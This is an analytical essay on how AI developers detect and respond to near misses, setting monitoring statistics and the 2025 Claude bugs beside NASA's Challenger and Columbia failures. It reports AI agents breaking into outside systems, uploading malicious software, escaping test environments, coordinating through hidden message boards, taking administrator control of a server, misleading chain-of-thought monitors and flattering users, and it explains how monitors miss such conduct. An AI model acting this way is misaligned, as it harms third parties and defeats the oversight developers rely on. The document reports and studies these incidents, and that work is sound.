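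Coverage can also lapse in a released product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, and after disclosing it, Anthropic revised its assessment of that risk for the worse. Companies can guard against such lapses by regularly sending a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier through every route a user could take. If the message isn't flagged on one route, the classifier has stopped working there.

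### How an incident from January came to light in August

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how hard it can be for a company to find out what its monitoring has not covered. The search began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In this scan, it found the three incidents that it published on 30 July.

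Anthropic's automated search initially missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and had too many transcripts to go through by hand, so it relied on an AI agent to search for them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. They discovered the January break-in when they scanned those transcripts.

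Anthropic therefore learned of the incident about seven months late. Its search in July had found three incidents, and a reader of that month's disclosure could reasonably have assumed there were no others. Neither discovery began with an alert from Anthropic's own monitors. A competitor's disclosure prompted the first search, and an outsider's need for records showed that the search had missed something. This is a reason to give outside investigators wide access even when a company trusts its own staff, because gathering records for someone else makes people check whether the records are complete.

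The company then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts from its internal security testers, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that work under other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

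That result is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding the four known incidents shows that the method can recognise incidents of that type. But Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search, so the result is weak evidence about misconduct that looks different or does not involve the internet. The search also used one version of the company's model to judge the conduct of others, so it could have missed misconduct because of a blind spot they shared.

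### Why most flags are false

People could not have done Claude's part of that search. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years of 2,000 hours each. One minute is also a very low estimate for difficult cases, such as the seven test runs that made up the four incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

If each of those runs left one transcript, fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts belonged to an incident. Anthropic made the first scan broad on purpose, and a web address in a transcript is usually harmless. But even a much more selective monitor will produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare.

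Three quantities determine how many flags are real. Call the share of transcripts that contain a violation p (the prevalence), the share of violations that the monitor flags d (the detection rate), and the share of harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake f (the false-alarm rate). Then

share of flags that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts in a month, 100 of which contain violations. A monitor that flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless transcripts will catch 90 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms. Although it classifies about 99% of transcripts correctly, only 90 of the 10,089 flags staff receive are real, or about one in 112.

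The table shows what happens if the company reduces the false-alarm rate and keeps everything else the same.

| False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 violations and its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the share of flags that were real violations would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For rare events, that share is roughly the prevalence times the detection rate, divided by the false-alarm rate, so it depends mostly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the prevalence. In practice, lowering the false-alarm rate usually lowers the detection rate too, because a monitor that needs more evidence before it flags anything misses more violations.

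Many companies deal with this by passing the flags to a second, more careful monitor, as Anthropic did in its search. If the second monitor in the example has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will keep 81 of the 90 real flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Staff then have 181 flags to read in a month, and 45% of them are real. But the two monitors together miss 19 violations, while the first alone missed ten. If both monitors tend to misjudge the same transcripts, the second will remove fewer of the false flags.

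A reviewer who has opened 111 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and will probably give it less attention. Sidhu and colleagues warn that it may get harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of alerts as AI systems grow. Anthropic has seen reviewers wrongly dismiss flags on its training environments as false positives.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

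A company can measure its false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. Misses are harder to count because they are among the unflagged ones. One way to estimate them is to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The inspector general's reviewers did this with hospital records, and it worked because harm was common in hospitals.

Random sampling fails for rare events. If reviewers read n random transcripts and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Suppose Anthropic's staff had read 3,000 random transcripts from the roughly 472 million that the first scan did not flag, and had found no violations. They could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained a violation, which would still allow for up to about 472,000 transcripts with violations.

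Another way to test a monitor is to give it cases already known to be bad and see how many it flags. Anthropic did this with the transcripts of its incidents, and its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and the classifiers on its coding product would have blocked two. But a set of new offline monitors that read the chain of thought missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors' assessment relied on this claim.

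In that case, the monitor covered the event but failed to flag it. Reading a model's reasoning usually gives a monitor more information, but the monitor can then adopt the model's mistakes. A human supervisor who learns about a job only from the person doing it has the same problem. Anthropic describes the result as concerning and is trying to make its offline monitors more robust.

The successes are limited evidence of how well the monitoring works. Anthropic built the live monitors after the July incidents and partly because of them, so we should expect them to catch those incidents. Three or four cases are also too few to estimate a detection rate. A monitor with a true detection rate of only 50% would still catch three incidents out of three one time in eight.

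### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Monitoring can also miss faults that involve no misbehaviour by a model. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model, which it described on 17 September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put stray characters into answers, so a user who asked a question in English might see a few words of Thai or Chinese, or code with obvious errors. The third interfered with how the system picks each next word, which made it choose worse ones.

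The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to the way engineers spread work across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log that it had found the root causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). The Decoder reported at the time that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

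Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic ran standard benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group of users. The evaluations missed the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a model writes a bad line of code, then notices the error and corrects it, the model will pass a test that scores only the final answer, even though the user saw the mistake.

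Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, suppose a model normally answers 400 out of 500 test questions correctly, and a bug spoils 0.8% of its answers. The model would lose about three correct answers, but chance alone makes the score vary by about nine in either direction, so nobody would notice the loss. If a bug spoiled 16% of answers, the model would lose 64 correct ones, and the drop would stand out provided that the test ran on the affected servers. One of the remedies Anthropic announced was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers, so the earlier tests had lacked coverage as well as sensitivity.

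Users did notice the problems, and their complaints could in principle have led Anthropic to the bugs sooner. But the three bugs overlapped in time, and each caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and through other companies' cloud services as well as its own. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have follow-up requests sent there, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Together, the complaints looked like random variation and pointed to no single cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problems were at first mistaken for normal variation in performance.

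Complaints produce false alarms, just as automated flags do. Some users of a popular product will always think it has got worse, so a company learns to discount them, usually correctly. Anthropic knew that negative reports had jumped on 29 August, but it did not immediately link them to that day's change in how it distributed requests, because such changes were routine. A way to connect a rise in complaints with recent changes would have helped.

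Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at customers' conversations, especially those the customer has not sent in as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. These limits have a purpose, since many customers would object to engineers reading their conversations whenever quality dipped. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same conflict between privacy and diagnosis in incident monitoring generally, and note that it persists even when companies remove names from the data. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating the feedback users choose to send, which keeps the privacy rules but still leaves diagnosis somewhat slower.

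The postmortem is Anthropic's account of its own failure, published while customers were angry. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed its unusual level of detail but called the period a very bad month for the reliability of the company's models. Outsiders cannot check the postmortem's percentages. Its admissions about testing are more credible, because a company trying to look good would have little reason to invent them.

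### Whether monitoring is keeping up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues, partly on the basis of its monitoring, that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models can do, and much less because of safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

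METR's reviewers saw more than the public did, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's unfavourable judgement on monitoring is therefore fairly credible, even though it rests largely on evidence Anthropic selected.

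If monitoring works mainly because models have limited capability, it will have to improve as they become more capable. The evidence so far suggests that oversight is weakening instead. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* drew on 25 expert interviews and published research to warn that the methods people use to oversee AI were likely to erode. The institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

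AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that recent models can solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down. That leaves a monitor with less to read. Developers can also accidentally train a model on its chain of thought, which could teach it to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but found in spring 2026 that it had happened in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations and rebuilt the software that manages its training environments.

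These trends make old measurements of a monitor unreliable. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of violations by last year's model but flags only 60% of violations by this year's. If the number of violations stays the same, correct flags will fall by a third. A manager may mistake this for an improvement, as with a fall in staff reports, and may even relax the rules for the new model. To tell better behaviour from worse detection, the company has to retest the monitor on known violations by the new model.

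## How near misses come to look normal

Detecting a near miss helps only if someone treats it as a warning. When an event does no harm, people can conclude either that the system nearly failed or that it withstood the problem, and the second conclusion is more comfortable. NASA's managers drew the second conclusion about the space shuttle's booster seals for more than four years, until a seal failure destroyed Challenger on 28 January 1986. Inspectors had taken the boosters apart after each flight and recorded the damage, and engineers had analysed it, so detection was not the main problem.

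### Damage to the booster seals

Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. Any erosion of the rubber therefore meant that the joint was not working as designed.

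Some engineers objected to the design before the first flight. In a 1977 test, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other under pressure, which loosened the seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two memos of protest, which the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch signed and sent, but the commission found no reply to either.

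Erosion first appeared on the second flight. The table shows how it got worse and why NASA kept flying.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why NASA kept flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody raised it in the reviews before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion of two main rings | Analysts put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
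| 15th, January 1985 | Gas had got past main rings and heated a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Managers blamed a weak leak test and ordered a stronger one |

The margin in 1984 was five thousandths of an inch, about 5%. The erosion in 1985 was almost twice the maximum analysts had given, and by then they had lowered their prediction to 0.070 inches. At NASA's top-level review before the next launch, officials discussed the failed ring but didn't mention that the damage far exceeded the prediction. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later agreed with a commissioner that in this case the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage increased.

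In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to NASA officials' claim that the O-ring seals had a safety factor of three. The officials based this on erosion having gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even if it hasn't collapsed, because its designers meant the beam not to crack at all.

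One precaution made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians blew air into each joint to check that the rings sealed, and NASA raised the pressure because putty could hide a bad ring in a weaker test. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings in narrow jets. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints went from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a reliable test.

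Managers also kept relying on the backup ring after NASA had officially stopped doing so. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because the backup ring might not seal if the first one failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the requirement the following March, less than a week before the next launch. Several of them told the commission they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

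Warnings became weaker as they moved up the organisation. After the cold flight of January 1985, one review received an 18-page briefing that mentioned low temperature, but the top-level review received a single page that left it out. In July Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and the most senior launch officials did not know it existed.

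The commission put much of the blame on such failures of communication. Better communication alone would probably not have been enough, because the people who passed on the facts also interpreted them reassuringly. In August 1985, headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion, which the commission thought should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight. But the people who gave the briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and NASA did.

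In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission that someone at Marshall had asked for it. Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed. Marshall's managers later called that entry an error.

### The night before the launch

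On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, a ring at 100 degrees stayed in contact with a metal surface as the metal moved away. At 75 degrees the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had still not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

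That evening Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference against launching below 53 degrees, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, presented this as its recommendation. According to testimony collected by the commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

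On the call the night before Challenger launched, Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, was asked to quantify his concern about the cold and could not. Six months earlier he had warned in a memo that a booster joint might fail and kill the crew. He had also seen that hot gas had blackened the grease between two O-rings on a cold flight in January 1985. But gas had also got past a ring on a 75-degree flight, so others on the call doubted that cold made the difference.

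Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready, but Lund later testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days afterwards.

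The engineers might have made a better case from data that NASA already held. The managers compared the temperatures of the damaged flights and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights with no damage. When the commission added those, it counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all four at 63 degrees or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results.

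With the joint at about 31 degrees, Challenger lifted off the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven astronauts died.

Feynman looked at the shuttle's main engines to find out whether the fault was limited to one project, and he saw the same lowering of standards there. A cracked turbine blade had counted as a failure under the rules. After inspectors found cracks in many blades, NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

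### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint but later repeated the pattern with a different part. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

The space shuttle's external tank was not supposed to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. NASA had come to see the resulting damage as a repair job between flights. The part of the tank that shed foam on Columbia's final flight had done so on at least six earlier flights, most recently three months before. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit, but managers did not get them. The board noted that these engineers, too, had to prove that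 the situation was unsafe.

### What a clean record proves

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights sounds stronger than it is. If each flight has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, then

probability of n safe flights = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of such a good record would be less than 5%. For small p the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. Section 3 applied the same rule to a random sample of transcripts.

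The 24 flights before Challenger ruled out only failure rates above roughly 12%, or one flight in eight or nine (3/n gives 12.5%, and the exact figure is 11.7%). NASA then flew 87 more missions before it lost Columbia, and those alone ruled out only rates above about 3.4%.

According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches. A record of 24 safe flights does little to settle which estimate is right. That record had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should then have given the managers' estimate a 56% chance of being right. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from its flight record alone.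 It lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

The 3/n bound also depends on assumptions that did not hold for Challenger. It requires the failure rate to stay the same from one trial to the next, but cold weather raised it. No earlier flight had the joint at 31 degrees, and when n = 0 there is no bound. Trials must also be independent, and someone has to notice the failures.

A count of safe returns also leaves out the most useful data. In the commission's table, two of the eight pairs of boosters recovered from the first nine flights had signs that hot gas had reached a ring, as did boosters from 12 of the next 15 flights. All 24 flights landed safely, so a manager who counted only landings would have seen a perfect record while the seals were getting worse.

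The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without deleting anything it shouldn't, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful deletions is three per 10,000 tasks. If the company then gives it a million tasks a month, up to 300 wrongful deletions a month would be consistent with that record. When the company switches to a new model, the bound no longer applies, because a different model completed those 10,000 tasks.

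Attackers make a clean record even less informative, because they choose when to strike. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison's comment on an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rehberger argues that vendors mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and then relax human oversight because "it worked last time".

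### How people judge a near miss

Experiments suggest that the NASA managers in the shuttle cases weren't unusual. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure.

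Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe the story in a later article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). The manager, short of time, skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft could keep transmitting because of where the sun happened to be. In the failure version, the sun was in a different position and the craft was lost. The manager's decisions were identical in both versions. Participants from the space industry judged them by the outcome, as students did, so experience in a risky field does not seem to protect people from this mistake.

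In another set of experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a likely sandstorm, which carried a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement shows that two groups saw the same failure data, but only one read a final paragraph about past near misses, which said the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other group.

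A rational person might also take some comfort from earlier safe drives, so Dillon and Tinsley checked whether participants felt safer because they had revised their estimate of the odds of failure. On the whole they had not. If that is right, showing a confident team the risk figures again may change little, because the team may already accept them.

Participants made one-off decisions about invented missions and lost nothing if their rover was wrecked. A real launch team has more at stake and more time to think, but it also has a schedule to keep and colleagues to answer to. The experiments isolate one cause of complacency but cannot show how much it contributed at NASA.

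### When airlines learn

Even organisations with strong incentives and good data may not learn from every near miss. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model compared each airline with its own record over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

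The study used "near miss" broadly. Georgetown University McDonough School of Business gives the aviation definition as any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected safety. Airlines could learn little from some of these events, which may explain part of the result. The improvement after accidents may also be partly chance, because an airline tends to do better after an unusually bad period anyway. The contrast between the two kinds of near miss is harder to explain by chance.

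In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016), Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those that seem benign might still be "slipping through the cracks". He said airlines concentrated on risks that had led to accidents in the past. Most kinds of failure are new for AI developers, so there are no past accidents to make them look dangerous.

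### Reading the event as a warning

The airline study and the experiments both suggest that people become more cautious after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, but take more risk if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found this in research on hazards such as hurricanes (cited in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains that they call a near miss "resilient" when good work prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when luck did. These are mostly two ways of seeing the same event, and people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

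Some people are more inclined than others to see a near miss as a warning. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* describes a ten-question scale built from the answers of 298 people recruited online. Scores predicted how someone would respond to a near-miss scenario. So unless a company has a rule for deciding whether an event is a warning, the decision may depend on who is on duty.

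A workable rule is to ask what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again. When a filter blocks dangerous instructions, the safeguard has worked as intended, and a team that has tested it has some reason to trust it. When an agent fails to delete a database only because its password has expired, nobody designed that safeguard, and the next password may be valid. The O-rings fall between these cases because the backup ring held in April 1985, but NASA had already declared that it could not rely on the backup.

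AI developers can sometimes test whether a near miss ended safely through resilience or luck by rerunning it, which NASA could not do with a shuttle flight. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a research model broke into outside accounts during a cybersecurity exercise, then stopped after identifying its surroundings as real. When Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, and the company concluded that the stop might have been lucky. A near miss that would usually end worse if repeated deserves the same response as an accident, and a developer can check for this with a few reruns.

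### The release that testers thought felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

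Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

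Like Boisjoly, the testers had noticed something through close contact with the product but could not quantify it, while the case for going ahead was supported by figures. Those figures were less reassuring than they seemed, because people often enjoy flattery, and a test of which version they prefer can therefore count it as an improvement. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

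OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the comparison tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its release checks, and let volunteers try some updates early. This moves the burden of proof back towards those who want to release. Testers will always have some vague worries, so a developer can't stop for every one, but it can require the team to find out what the worry is about before going ahead. In this case, a few dozen conversations in which a user proposed a bad idea would probably have been enough to do that. Companies also have to choose whether to stop work already under way, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it decided not to stop an evaluation.

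OpenAI's sycophantic release is better evidence that favourable metrics can outweigh expert unease than that the company had come to accept sycophancy as normal. A single bad release does not amount to drift, and this one lasted only days because millions of people could see the fault. A fault that users liked without noticing it could have lasted much longer.

### Mild behaviour that turned serious

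Developers publish most major models with a "system card" that describes how they tested the model and what it did. A behaviour described in a system card has already been detected, reported and analysed, as the O-ring erosion was.

In September 2026 Anthropic traced its cybersecurity incidents to two tendencies that its system cards had already described in milder forms. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The other was recklessness, as when Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials.

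Claude Mythos 5's serious misconduct did real damage. Fifteen systems installed malicious software that the model had uploaded, and it used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic edited the evidence to undercut the model's claim that it was in a simulation, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

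The system cards could have helped the behaviour pass as normal. Once a company has described a tendency and released the model anyway, the next example is no longer new, and "we have seen this before" can become a reason not to investigate. NASA's reviewers dismissed erosion in this way, as within their experience. But nothing Anthropic has published shows that its staff reasoned like this. At least one serious incident, in January 2026, also seems to have happened before some of the mild examples became known, so this was not a simple progression from mild to serious.

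Anthropic judged the incidents more severely over time, whereas NASA became more lenient. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs.

The baseline can still shift. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The intended rate is zero, but 30% looks like a success next to 80%. Anthropic still calls the newer models' rates concerning, though it is unsure how far they apply to real situations. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

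### Does the comparison with NASA hold?

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with NASA, drawing on four mechanisms they identify in earlier disasters. Production pressure discourages caution, and past success falsely reassures people. Through "structural secrecy", the ordinary division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it, even though no one is hiding it. Independent oversight also weakens as regulators come to trust the firms they regulate.

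They illustrate these with Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small anomalies informally, and did not know what to do when an unfamiliar combination of them occurred. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI developers. Companies compete with each other, as do the United States and China. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Safety staff may lack the authority to change a decision, and several have publicly resigned over priorities. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues propose treating earlier releases as "precedent rather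 than proof", so that each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety. They would also require written answers to safety objections, and give the power to stop a release to people outside the chain of command of those who want to ship it.

The evidence for the mechanisms is uneven. Anyone can read a safety framework and see that the developer enforces it on itself. Structural secrecy is harder to establish from outside because the evidence comes largely from people who left unhappy. Staff who saw their concerns dealt with had less reason to resign in public.

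The paper's three cases also all ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say they chose them because investigators had documented them unusually well, and that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. This is a fair defence of their explanation, but it means the cases can't be used to predict how likely a disaster is. If 90% of organisations that suffer disasters are under production pressure, and so are 90% of those that don't, we can't judge an AI developer's risk from whether it is under such pressure. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to railways. That makes it more likely that AI developers are affected too, but it also suggests that many organisations are affected without having a catastrophe.

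Hindsight is a related problem. After an accident, investigators can pick out the memos that proved right and overlook the many warnings that came to nothing. Boisjoly's memo is less open to this problem, because he wrote it six months before the launch and named the part that failed. But nobody has counted how many equally urgent memos NASA received about parts that never failed. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for their theory exists only after a failure, but they propose a partial test that does not need one. The test is whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or in response to competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

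AI developers also know far more about this danger than NASA did in 1986. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models might fail. The paper argues that awareness is not enough while the organisational structure stays the same, though it acknowledges that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia disaster supports the argument. By 2003 NASA had been through a presidential commission, and Vaughan had published a book on how it came to accept the O-ring erosion, but it still came to accept the foam strikes.

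The last objection is that companies little more than a decade old have no settled standard to drift from. Barkett and colleagues treat the missing standard as an added danger. But without an identifiable standard, nobody can show that a company has departed from it, so the theory becomes very hard to test.

The objection is weaker when the company has written down what it expects. NASA's designers expected no gas to touch the rings, so the first scorched ring was a departure from the design, whatever the rest of the rocket industry did. AI developers have made many such statements. Anthropic told the models in its evaluation prompts that they had no internet access, and OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy before it released the sycophantic model. An outsider could collect these statements, list the times events contradicted them, and check whether the company then changed the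 system or the statement.

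## How alerts are triaged and escalated

Once a company detects a problem, someone has to decide how serious it is and whether to tell a person who can stop the work. OpenAI's staff faced that decision several times before July 2026, when agents under evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen agents breaking their limits about six weeks before the intrusion.

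### What OpenAI saw and decided

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing several research models in closed environments. Most agents were supposed to work separately, and many to have no internet access. In May some of them began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. By the end of the month agents had also found ways to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

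| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No recorded action |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Opened a security incident and rebuilt the server |
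| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an attack | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
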